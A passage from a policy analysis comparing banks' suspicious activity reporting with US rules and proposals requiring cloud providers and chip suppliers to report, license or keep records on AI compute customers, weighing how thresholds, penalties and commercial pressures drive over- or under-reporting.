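### Matching files and judging purposes

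A duty to report on AI compute would cover some of the same companies. Amazon and Google both run large cloud businesses and would presumably automate their reports there too. According to McNulty, Amazon's cloud division sent far fewer reports of abuse material than its AI projects did. Amazon says the division removes such material when it is discovered on the services it hosts. The law does not require cloud companies to search their customers' storage, so the division may send few reports only because it learns of little abuse material. The number of reports on compute customers would likewise depend on whether companies also had to look for suspicious customers.

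The biggest difference is in what companies have to recognize. NCMEC shares a list of image codes with companies, and its analysts check each image at least three times before adding its code. The list held more than 12.1 million codes at the end of 2025. A company can compare any file with it, and a person who opens the file can usually tell whether a match is right. No such list exists for dangerous uses of rented chips. A customer training a model to design vaccines may use the same hardware, for as long and at the same intensity, as one who wants to design a pathogen. Renting a great deal of computing power is also legal and usually innocent, whereas possessing abuse material is a crime for almost anyone.

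A report about a compute customer's purpose would therefore resemble Meta's guesses about age more than Amazon's image matches, because the evidence would be indirect. Investigators might not be able to act on that evidence without more explanation, and mistakes would be harder to find. Amazon discovered 1,093,671 mistaken reports because its staff could look at the pictures, but a cloud company that wrongly reported a customer might never find out.

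## What the rules ask of cloud and data-center operators

A cloud company may have to guess at its customers' purposes, depending on what the law makes it report. The Commerce Department has written two sets of duties for firms that sell or rent out AI computing. A proposal from January 2024 would have made American cloud providers report foreign customers who train large AI models. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 restricts foreign data centers that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, mainly by requiring licenses. Most of the duties in the 2026 rule give a firm less reason to file defensively than a bank has, because the trigger is a measurable quantity or because being cautious means losing a sale. The 2024 proposal would have given firms incentives closer to a bank's.

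### Reports on foreign customers who train large models

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export controls, published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It followed from two presidential orders. A 2021 order required Commerce to make American IaaS providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. A 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report any foreign customer who uses a provider's service to train a large AI model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious ..."

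That phrase describes the model, not the customer's intentions. The relevant capabilities included finding software vulnerabilities and generating disinformation, which many large general-purpose models can do. A foreign university training a chatbot for its students could therefore have triggered the duty. Commerce planned to publish technical conditions for deciding which models counted, which could include the amount of computing used to pre-train a model. A computing threshold would make the trigger resemble the fixed one for CTRs.

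The provider would still have had to work out whether a customer had reached the threshold. A provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but often not what the customer runs on them. Suppose Commerce had chosen 10^26 operations, a figure the 2023 order used provisionally, and a foreign customer had rented 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months. The chips could have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time at peak 16-bit speed, but only about 0.6 × 10^26 at 40 percent of peak, a more realistic pace for training. The customer might also have been training several smaller models instead of one large one, or answering users' questions with a finished model.

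The proposal was unclear about whether the provider would have to report this customer. One passage applied the duty when a customer dealt with the provider "to train" a covered model. Another required only that the transaction "could allow" such training, as this rental would. The enforcement section was broader still, covering transactions that "might result in a customer obtaining or using" a covered model. A provider that followed the broadest wording would have reported every foreign customer with a large enough cluster. Many of those reports would have been needless, but filing them would have required no more judgment than filing a CTR on a supermarket's cash deposits.

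The duty applied only if the provider had "knowledge." Commerce defined this as certainty or awareness of a high probability, and officials could infer awareness from conscious disregard or willful avoidance of the facts. This is a higher standard than a bank's "reason to suspect." A bank analyst who sees a one in ten chance of wrongdoing may well have to file a SAR, though that chance is not a high probability. However, Commerce's definition also included "reason to know," and the enforcement section covered a provider that "knows or should know" of a transaction, so a cautious compliance officer would prepare for the lower standard.

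The provider would have had 15 days to report, half of a bank's usual 30. It would have sent Commerce the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, along with notice of the training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked what else the report should contain but did not propose a narrative. Without one, a provider that was nearly certain and one that was only being careful would have sent the same form, so the report would have been as coarse as the one in Takáts's model.

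### Red flags and resellers

Commerce also asked whether providers should report "red flags" to it or another agency. It defined red flags as patterns, practices or activities that indicate the possible existence of malicious cyber activity. These reports would have been much like SARs, but with an even lower threshold, because almost anything unusual can indicate possible malicious activity. They would also have lacked the $5,000 minimum that keeps small sums out of banks' mandatory reports.

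The other question was which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model. Measurable signs, such as renting more than 5,000 linked chips for more than 60 days, would have left the provider little to decide. If the list had included a sign such as "unusual reluctance to describe the project," the provider would have had to use its own judgment, as a banker does when deciding whether a customer's cash deposits are suspicious.

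Another duty concerned foreign resellers, which buy computing from an American provider and sell it on. If a provider received evidence of malicious activity, or of a reseller failing to check its customers' identities, it would have had to report any malicious activity, close the accounts involved and end its relationship with the reseller within 30 days. A bank can report a customer and keep the account open, but a provider that had to give up a reseller would lose revenue with every mistaken report. That would discourage it from acting on weak evidence, or from looking for evidence at all.

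### Penalties under the proposal

The proposed penalties came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, one of the laws both orders relied on. The statute allows a civil penalty of $250,000 (before inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation carries up to 20 years in prison. Commerce expected unintentional violations to lead mostly to civil penalties. Its examples of violations were all omissions, such as failing to check identities, file a yearly certification or report a covered transaction.

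For large rentals, these maximums far exceed what a bank faces for missing a single report. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, the six-month rental of 10,000 H100s would cost about $88 million. If officials treated the whole rental as one transaction, the maximum civil penalty for failing to report it would be about $175 million, compared with $500 for a single negligent violation by a bank.

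Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a report costs $100 and the chance of discovery is 5 percent. A provider that expected the maximum penalty would save money by reporting whenever the chance of covered training exceeded about 1 in 88,000. Officials rarely impose the maximum, but a provider that expected a $1 million penalty would still save money by reporting above a chance of 1 in 500, which is far below the "high probability" at which the duty was supposed to begin. Providers would therefore have had a strong incentive to report doubtful cases, although only foreign customers with access to a great deal of computing could have raised such doubts.

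Commerce estimated that handling reports from resellers and reports on foreign customers would take a manager only a day to a week per year, which implies that it expected few reports. It was much less sure how many firms the proposal would affect, and gave a range of 25 to 1,837. The higher figure includes all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't resell cloud services.

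The proposal's explanatory text doesn't mention any protection for a provider whose customer sues over a mistaken report. Commerce did ask about "safe harbor activities," but it meant security practices that could exempt a provider from identity checks. Providers would also have had to tell customers, at least in general terms, about the disclosure of identifying information, whereas a bank must keep a SAR secret. A foreign customer who knew about the reports could object or move to a provider in another country, so providers would have had somewhat more reason than banks to avoid needless reports.

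### What remains of the proposal

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had called for the training report. The reporting duty was still only a proposal, so no provider had yet had to file a report. Commerce can still base customer identity checks on the 2021 order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term and which the revocation left in place, but it would probably need a new order to revive the training report. For now, the report is best treated as an example of how officials might write such a duty.

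### The 2026 threshold

American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but the companies could apparently rent time on the same chips in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, as the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the rule against this practice. It requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips or servers to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center gives or will give restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP." A restricted company is one whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

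Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip computing power in US export controls. It multiplies the trillions of operations that a chip can perform per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over many chips:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

A data center therefore crosses the threshold when it gives restricted companies access to 758 H100s, which fill 95 eight-chip servers. For newer Nvidia chips, the threshold is 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

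This is a low threshold compared with the 10^26 operations in the 2023 order. A cluster of 758 H100s would have to run at peak 16-bit speed for more than four years to perform that many operations. The 2023 figure also counts the operations used to train one model, which a provider may not be able to see, whereas aggregate TPP counts the hardware customers can access, which an operator can read from its own contracts.

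Operators can respond to a fixed threshold by staying just below it, as bank customers do when they split cash deposits. A data center could limit its restricted customers to 750 H100s, for example. Splitting the chips between sites might not help, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that share work over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to restricted companies from the rest.

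The 2026 rule doesn't cover computing rented from data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A foreign company that rents 10,000 H100s in Virginia is therefore outside the rule, even if it is Chinese. The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers' foreign customers wherever the chips were, though not the providers' foreign subsidiaries.

### When a data center won't identify its customers

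An operator can't determine who owns its customers as reliably as it can count chips. The supplier knows even less because it has to rely on what the operator tells it. To show that it lacked knowledge of a restricted use, a supplier "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the data center's KYC checks. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.

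If the data center will not or cannot provide the information, the rule treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead. Suppose a chip supplier asks a Japanese data center about its tenants, and the data center replies that its contracts are confidential. Even if the supplier has no particular reason to think that any tenant is Chinese, it must clear up the question, apply for a license or give up the sale. A banker whose customer refused to answer a similar question would weigh the refusal along with everything else known about the customer.

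The supplier must also keep records that support a decision to go ahead without a license. American banks complained about similar paperwork when they had to document decisions not to file a report, and the rule could lead suppliers to produce a lot of defensive paperwork. But suppliers would hand over these records only if Commerce asked, so officials would not receive a large volume of weak reports.

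The duty to look behind customers can extend to a customer's tenants and those tenants' own clients. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a supplier may need a license if it has reason to know that a data center rents to an unrestricted company that is training advanced models for a restricted one. For example, the unrestricted company could be a Singaporean start-up training a model for a client in Shanghai. A supplier cannot find out whom a model is for by counting chips, so here the rule depends on judgment almost as much as a SAR does.

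According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers whose sale doesn't need a license must also warn the buyer that using the chips for restricted companies above the threshold will require one. The buyer then has to apply if its use changes. Data centers that were already providing such access have 90 days from November 19, 2026 (until February 17, 2027) to obtain a license to continue.

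### The cost of caution under a licensing rule

A bank can protect itself by filing a report for $100 and keeping the customer, but a chip supplier that wants the same protection has to refuse the order or apply for a license. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the maximum civil penalty for a violation is the greater of $300,000 (before inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction. Suppose a supplier expects a $10 million profit on a $30 million order and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sale will lead to the maximum penalty of $60 million. Refusing the order would give up $10 million to avoid an expected penalty of $60,000. The risk is greater if the data center has refused to answer questions, because going ahead could then look like a knowing violation, which is a crime if it is willful.

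A precautionary license application is the nearest equivalent to a needless SAR, and it costs a supplier less than refusing the customer. If suppliers applied whenever they had doubts, officials would have to find the dangerous cases among many harmless ones, much as the government does in Takáts's model. The comparison is limited because an applicant has to wait for an answer and may lose the customer, which gives it a reason to leave out the weakest cases. It also receives a decision each time and can learn what officials consider risky, while a bank usually hears nothing about its SARs.

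According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), Treasury, FinCEN's parent department, wrote the rule with the National Security Council. But the rule imposes no general duty to report suspicious customers.

### Shipment reports and recommender systems

The rule requires two kinds of routine report. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Although the exemption benefits the recipient, the firm sending the chips must file the reports, according to Morrison Foerster's summary. Each report covers one month and is due on the first business day of the next, so a shipment on Monday, November 30 had to be reported by Tuesday, December 1.

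The reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier can take nearly all of this from its sales records. The reports are a condition of the exemption, so a supplier that fails to file one may have made an unlicensed export. This gives suppliers a strong reason to report every exempt shipment but no reason to report anything else.

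The other routine report concerns commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. Computing that restricted companies use only for these systems doesn't require a license if someone files an online report with Commerce. Unlike a SAR, which raises a suspicion about a customer, this report claims that the customer's use is harmless. The risk is therefore the opposite of defensive filing, because the filer gains by making the claim too readily. A customer can use many of the same chips to rank videos one week and train a language model the next, so officials would need some way to check that the customer still used the computing only for recommender systems.

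### A request to disclose past violations

The 2026 rule also reinterprets an older one. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. Many firms took this to cover sales to such companies but not sales to a data center that rented computing to them. Commerce now maintains that the 2023 control always applied if a restricted company was the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it used more than 50 percent of the data center's total computing. Commerce advises that "entities in violation of this requirement should submit a voluntary self disclosure."

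The firms had some grounds for their narrower reading. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider did not send the user any goods, software or technology. Morrison Foerster calls the new claims about past deployments "contestable."

The 50 percent test can apply to data centers well below the new threshold. If a facility with 1,000 H100s rents 600 of them to a Chinese company, the company has access to about 9.5 million TPP. That is under 12 million, but the company uses most of the facility's computing, so the older control applies on Commerce's reading. If a facility with 20,000 H100s rents 1,000 to a Chinese company, the company has access to 15.8 million TPP, which exceeds the new threshold but is only 5 percent of the facility's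 total.

A supplier reviewing its 2024 sales may not know whether its customers were above or below 50 percent. A tenant's share could have changed from month to month, and it might depend on whether one counts chips rented or hours used. A supplier that stays silent could be penalized if officials later discover a violation, while self-disclosure normally reduces the penalty under the export regulations. A nervous supplier might therefore disclose sales it considers lawful, much as banks file suspicious activity reports defensively.

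A supplier that discloses a violation is also in a very different position from a bank that files a SAR, because it is reporting itself rather than somebody else. The supplier has to pay lawyers, invites questions about its other sales and may weaken its argument that the older control never covered rented computing. As a result, suppliers could easily disclose too little.

Commerce could use the disclosures as an early test of whether suppliers are overfiling defensively. If most came from suppliers whose customers clearly rented less than half of their computing to restricted companies, that would suggest suppliers were filing out of fear. If most described rentals well above half, officials would have received the cases they wanted. Outsiders could judge the result only if Commerce published how many disclosures it received and how many it closed without finding a violation.

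### How the duties compare

| Duty | Trigger | Penalty for a missed report | Cost of a needless report | Protection for the filer | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR by a bank | Suspicion | Civil or criminal penalties | Staff time; sometimes the customer | Broad safe harbor and secrecy | FinCEN and law enforcement |
| Training report (2024 proposal) | Fixed threshold for the model, but the provider has to infer its use | Civil or criminal penalties | Little staff time; the customer may object | None mentioned | Commerce |
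| Red-flag report (2024 idea) | Suspicion | Not specified | Probably little | None mentioned | Commerce or another agency |
| Monthly shipment report (2026) | Fixed: any exempt shipment | Possible loss of the exemption | Clerical time | Little need for it | Commerce |
| Recommender report (2026) | Fixed: use of the exclusion | License requirement applies | Clerical time | Little need for it | Commerce |
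| Self-disclosure (2026) | The firm's view of its own past sales | Penalties for the underlying violation | Legal fees and an investigation | Usually a lower penalty | Commerce |

The red-flag report would have come closest to recreating the banks' situation, because a low level of suspicion would have triggered it and filing would have cost little. The training report would have done so to the extent that providers had to guess what their customers were running. Commerce could have removed most of the guesswork by basing the duty on chips rented, as the 2026 rule does, but this would have led to more reports on harmless customers.

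A weak SAR may still help an investigator who finds it in a search years later. Commerce is the main reader of nearly all the compute reports, so a weak report on a compute customer would be much less likely to help in this way unless Commerce shared it with investigators. The 2024 proposal did not describe a shared database.

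## Whether cloud providers would file too many reports

No compute reporting scheme has yet produced public filing data that could show whether cloud providers report too much. The 2024 proposal never became binding, and the shipment reports under the 2026 rule have a fixed trigger, so suppliers need little judgment to decide when to file. For now, the evidence comes from studies of what providers can observe about their customers and from comments that companies and advocacy groups sent to the Commerce Department in 2024.

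### Proposals for checking compute customers

Before Commerce wrote its proposal, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how banks' KYC checks could apply to firms that rent out AI computing. A provider would verify the identity and owners of any customer whose total use crossed a threshold. They suggested an initial threshold of about the computing OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, then one of the most capable models. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate a customer's total without looking at its data. Warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would give providers time to do the checks.

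The government would also define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would report customers who matched them. A provider could check some of the criteria against a list, such as the Entity List of foreign organizations that face extra export restrictions. Other criteria, such as an unclear source of funding or a director's affiliation with a research institution in a country of concern, would require judgment. A nervous provider could easily report a harmless start-up on either ground. But the duty would apply only to customers above the threshold, which would limit the number of needless reports. Egan and Heim rejected a threshold low enough to cover all AI models, partly because it would produce too much information to be useful.

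The lessons Egan and Heim draw from banking are mostly about reporting too little. Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and more customers tried to evade it. Egan and Heim conclude that regulators of compute providers should be willing to impose substantial penalties for deliberate violations, while also coaching the providers. That is sensible advice for a new scheme, but the 1985 surge came before SARs existed and presumably consisted mostly of cash reports. The same penalties could encourage more overfiling when the duty to report depends on suspicion.

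Later proposals rely even more on measured quantities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model above a set amount of computing. The ceiling might start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 presidential order, and experts would revise it regularly. KYC checks would be one tool, alongside chip registries, licenses and limits built into the hardware. A provider would mainly have to refuse customers and keep records that auditors could inspect, so filing extra reports would give it little protection. Most duties in the 2026 Commerce rule also depend on a quantity, aggregate TPP.

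### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what information cloud providers already hold, based on conversations with people in the industry and the privacy policies of large and small providers.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it can help show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, with false details |
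| Type of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | How much computing the customer used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic in a cluster | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the customer is training a large model | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity of individual chips | At some providers | Whether the customer is training a large model | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
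| The customer's code and data | Normally not | Details such as the type of training data | The service already hides them |

Heim and colleagues concluded that providers can probably distinguish large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) and can count the operations involved. They did not test this on customers trying to hide their activity.

Industry groups said that providers see much less of what their customers do. According to SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, a provider normally sees only how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud firms, told Commerce that providers had no way of knowing when customers were training an AI model. The US-China Business Council (USCBC 2024) said that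 providers generally stay out of customers' workloads for privacy and security reasons.

Both sides agree that providers can count chips and normally can't read code. They disagree about whether a provider can infer training from signs such as network traffic. The largest cloud companies may well be able to do this when a small hosting firm can't. Neither side claims that a provider can tell whether a customer will use its finished model for cyberattacks, so if providers had to report dangerous purposes, even the best-equipped would have to guess.

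### What commenters expected in 2024

Commerce received 522 comments on its proposal, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Several commenters predicted that vague wording would lead to many reports. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed out that almost any AI model could help a criminal, even if only by generating phone numbers to dial, and concluded that providers would have to report every foreign customer who used AI. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on digital privacy, similarly argued in CDT (2024) that nearly every model that generates text or images can produce disinformation.

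SIIA objected to the definition of training as any process by which a model learns from data. That definition could include fine-tuning, in which a customer adjusts an existing model with a relatively small amount of extra training. SIIA warned that providers would collect and report "mounds of data" and might overwhelm the officials enforcing the rule. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) raised the same concern about a separate proposal to make AI developers and owners of large clusters report to Commerce every quarter, arguing that officials would have to review large amounts of information quickly.

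CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, objected that Commerce had not explained what threat the training reports addressed or why it was more important to watch the training of models than their use (CSET 2024). A criminal can cause harm with an existing open-source model without training one. The lack of explanation matters for the quality of reports as well as their number, because a provider can't pick out the useful cases if the agency hasn't decided what it is looking for.

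Most of these commenters represent companies that wanted lighter duties, and all of them were predicting behavior nobody had observed. Their predictions also depended on technical conditions that Commerce had promised but not yet published. BSA (2024), a software trade group with no connection to the Bank Secrecy Act, proposed a fixed trigger of 10^26 operations, which would have excluded nearly all fine-tuning. The group admitted that its threshold would cover some harmless customers and miss powerful smaller models. The comments are therefore good evidence that lawyers would read vague wording broadly, but they offer little evidence of how many reports a clear threshold would produce.

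### Why providers might report too much

Cloud providers would have a harder time than banks clearing innocent customers. A bank analyst who receives an alert about a restaurant can compare the deposits with the account's history, but a cloud analyst normally can't look at the code behind a flagged training run. Some providers also sell "confidential computing," which blocks their own access to the customer's data. If the duty to report depends on the customer's purpose, the analyst may have no way to resolve the doubt, and filing will look safer than closing the alert.

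Heavy penalties add to this pressure, especially if they fall on individuals. In its comment, the Global Network Initiative, a group concerned with privacy and free expression, read the proposal as meaning that senior managers named as responsible for compliance might be personally liable. A manager gets only a small part of the profit from keeping a customer but would bear all of a personal penalty, so the manager may want to file even when it is against the company's interest. Filing would also take little effort, because software could complete most of the form from billing records. But an automated system can multiply errors quickly, as Amazon's million mistaken reports of abuse images show.

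Very few customers rent enough computing to train the largest models. Reaching 10^26 operations on H100 chips at 40 percent of their peak speed takes about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below a threshold of this size or well above it. They also point out that a customer placing an order this large usually negotiates with sales staff, so the provider has a chance to ask what the computing is for.

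This was an expectation in 2023, not a count of customers. Egan and Heim noted that the computing needed for training was doubling every six to twelve months, so more customers would cross a fixed threshold each year. If a provider had 150 such customers and the number doubled every year, it would have 1,200 after three years, which would still be a manageable number of reports.

### When losing the customer costs more than the penalty

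Providers also have commercial reasons not to report. SIIA expected foreign customers to move to foreign providers, or to their own hardware, if American providers demanded confidential information about their work. Losing a large compute customer would cost a provider far more than losing the restaurant's account would cost a bank.

Suppose a provider expects to make a $20 million profit on a six-month rental. A report costs $100 to file, and the government has a 5 percent chance of discovering any covered training the provider fails to report. The table shows how likely the rental must be to involve covered training before reporting it saves the provider money. The larger penalty is roughly the maximum under the 2024 proposal for the $88 million rental in the earlier example.

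| Chance that the report drives the customer away | Provider expects a $1 million penalty | Provider expects a $175 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 100 | Never worth reporting | 2.3% |

A cloud provider could report almost all of its customers or none of them, depending on the penalty it expects for staying silent and the chance that a report would lose it the customer. Both are hard to predict. If a report carries a 1 in 100 chance of losing a customer worth $20 million, its expected cost is $200,000. A provider that expects to lose only $50,000 by staying silent would therefore not report, even if it were certain of wrongdoing. With a large enough penalty, it would report even when it was fairly sure the customer was harmless.

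A fixed reporting threshold would weaken providers' commercial reason not to report customers. If every American provider had to report every customer above the threshold, a report would not imply suspicion, and a customer would gain nothing by switching to another American provider. The customer could still move to a foreign provider that had no such duty.

### Why providers might report too little

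The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that providers would have to report every foreign AI customer, and also that they couldn't know when customers were training a model. Each claim makes sense under a different wording of the reporting duty. If providers must report any rental that *could* allow dangerous training, those that know little about what their customers are doing have to report nearly everyone. If they must report only training they know about, the same lack of knowledge lets them stay silent and gives them a reason not to find out more. Online platforms have the second kind of duty for child sexual abuse material, since the law requires them to report what they find but not to search for it.

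Providers might also break the law by reporting. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts how companies that offer computing or storage to the public may share customer records with the government. Salgado and Litt (2024) argued in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the proposed duty to hand over records without legal process conflicted with this law. According to CDT, the government would need at least a subpoena for names and payment details, and might need a court order for some records of IP addresses. SIIA and the software group BSA raised the same objection.

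If they are right, a provider could face a penalty for not filing and legal trouble for filing, but a bank has a broad safe harbor for its reports. Some providers would probably have waited for a court to settle the question. CDT argued that the general powers behind the proposal could not override such a specific statute, so Congress would be better placed than Commerce to remove the conflict.

Some firms could also overreport while others underreport. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected well-resourced providers to interpret the rules cautiously and overreach, and smaller ones to operate under constant legal uncertainty. A malicious customer would have good reason to choose a small provider with weak checks. The total number of reports could then be high even though the most important ones were missing.

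The largest providers might also leave some AI development unreported. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at the big cloud companies or in partnership with them. A duty to report only outside customers would not cover a provider that trains models on its own chips. A provider might also hesitate to report an AI developer that is its business partner. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover internal use too.

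### How the trigger changes the number of reports

Suppose a provider has 200,000 accounts, of which 150 are above a compute threshold. With a fixed trigger, it files at most 150 initial reports. If it must instead report suspicious customers, and its software raises alerts on 2 percent of accounts each month, it will have 4,000 alerts a month, or 48,000 a year. The number of reports then depends on how many alerts the provider closes without filing.

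The last column of the table is based on an official who needs four hours to read and check each report and works 1,800 hours a year. All the numbers are illustrative except the rate of one report for every 25 alerts, which comes from the large American banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey.

| Duty to report | Reports in a year | Officials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every account above the threshold, once | 150 | 0.3 |
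| Every account above the threshold, each quarter | 600 | 1.3 |
| Suspicious accounts of any size, one alert in 25 filed | 1,920 | 4.3 |
| Suspicious accounts of any size, one alert in ten filed | 4,800 | 11 |
| Suspicious accounts of any size, every alert filed | 48,000 | 107 |
| Suspicious accounts above the threshold only, every alert filed | 36 | 0.1 |

Fear of penalties can increase the number of reports tenfold, from 4,800 to 48,000, without any change in what customers do. It has very little effect when the duty covers only accounts above the threshold, as in Egan and Heim's scheme, where a customer must cross the threshold before anyone compares it with the high-risk profiles. If the software flags 2 percent of 150 such accounts each month, the provider has three alerts to review. Large customers might look suspicious more often than small ones, but even if the software flagged 20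 percent of them every month, the provider would file at most 360 reports a year.

With a high threshold, however, the government would hear nothing about the other 199,850 accounts. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models that need little computing already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and they would leave those risks to other safeguards. The few reports that were filed might not be useful either. If all 150 large customers were harmless, every report would be needless, even though none would be defensive.

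### Thresholds and split workloads

The evidence from banks favors a fixed reporting threshold if the main aim is to prevent defensive filing. The threshold still has to measure something the provider can see, such as chip-hours. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use can be two to four times what the final training run requires, because the developer also runs experiments. A threshold based on total use would therefore catch some customers whose largest training run was well below it.

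Customers could split their work to stay under a fixed threshold, as bank customers split cash deposits. A customer who needed 1.2 × 10^26 operations could buy half from each of two providers, and neither would see more than 10^26. Splitting a training run is harder than making several deposits of $9,000, though. Egan and Heim explain that developers prefer one large cluster because the chips need fast connections to each other, and spreading the run across distant sites would slow it down. A patient customer might avoid the slowdown by training at one provider for three months, then copying the partly trained model to another and continuing there.

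If customers split their work to stay under a reporting threshold, a government might require providers to report customers who seem to be doing so. Providers would then have to judge which customers look suspicious, which the fixed threshold was designed to avoid. The fixed threshold for cash had the same effect on American banks, which file many reports of suspected structuring, the splitting of transactions to stay below the threshold. A cloud customer that stopped at 90 percent of the compute threshold might be evading the rule or might have finished its project, and a cautious provider would report it either way.

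It would be better to add up the use of accounts with the same owner and to look centrally for customers who split their use. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about customers who buy from several of them. One option is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. Antitrust law may restrict such cooperation between competitors, so Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or statutory protection.

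### Protecting decisions not to report

Some duties will still require judgment, and a provider needs to be able to close a case without expecting an official to second-guess it. Compute rules could go further than the October 2025 answers to American banks by protecting any provider that followed a reasonable written procedure, even if the customer later turned out to be dangerous. The protection should not cover a provider that ignored clear evidence.

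The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted a simpler safe harbor, in which providers would ask customers to certify whether their models met the technical conditions and could rely on the answer. This would eliminate most defensive reports, but a dishonest customer would lie. Heim and colleagues suggest a stronger version, in which the provider compares the customer's description with what it can observe. If a customer claimed to be running a finished model but its network traffic looked like large-scale training, the provider could ask for an explanation before deciding whether to report.

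The software group BSA proposed that foreign customers report to the government themselves once their computing use passed a threshold. The provider would only check that the customer had sent its notice. This might avoid the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, because the provider would not be disclosing the customer's records. It would also greatly reduce defensive filing, since whether a notice was sent is a simple fact to check. But officials would depend on the customer for information about the model, so they would need a way to verify at least some of it.

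### Records and audits

Governments don't need a report on every customer whose details might later be useful. Heim and colleagues distinguish between keeping records and reporting. In many cases, a provider would store information about its customers and hand it over only when the authorities had a legal basis for demanding it.

IRS Criminal Investigation mostly uses SARs to look up people it already suspects, which supports this approach. Stored records could serve the same kind of search without requiring providers to decide in advance who is suspicious. Investigators would have to know which provider to ask, but that is easier with a few large cloud companies than with thousands of banks.

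How long providers keep the records would matter a lot. The 2024 proposal required them to keep identity records for two years after a customer closed an account or last used it. CDT considered this disproportionate and warned that the records would attract hackers. BSA, the software group, wanted a maximum of 90 days. SARs often become useful much later than that, so this limit would probably lose much of the benefit. Keeping records longer only for customers above the threshold would preserve the most valuable ones while protecting most people's privacy.

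Auditors could then check a sample of accounts. If the trigger for reporting were fixed, they would only have to compare billing records with the provider's reports. If providers had to judge what to report, auditors should examine both reported and unreported customers and count baseless reports as errors too. If auditors looked only for missed reports, providers would learn to overfile, as American banks did. The Italian inspection study suggests that audits need not lead to excessive reporting, at least while providers are still reporting too little.

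### Fees, feedback and staff

A fee for each report, which Takáts recommends for banks, would do little here. Under a fixed trigger, the provider has no choice about whether to report, so the fee would be only a tax. Under a suspicion trigger, the fee would have to be large to have much effect. Without a fee, a provider that expects a $1 million penalty and doesn't fear losing the customer would report once the chance of wrongdoing reached 0.2 percent. A $100 fee would raise that threshold to only 0.4 percent, and raising it to 10 percent would take a $4,900 fee. If providers do fear losing customers, that fear already discourages reporting as much as a large fee would, and adding a real fee would discourage reports that officials need.

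Feedback is more promising because there could be so few reports. FinCEN can't tell banks what became of each of the millions of SARs it receives, but an agency that received 150 reports from a provider could respond to every one. It could say whether each report contained what officials needed, even if it had to keep an investigation secret. This would give providers a better basis for closing similar cases. The agency would first have to answer CSET's question about what threat the reports are meant to reveal.

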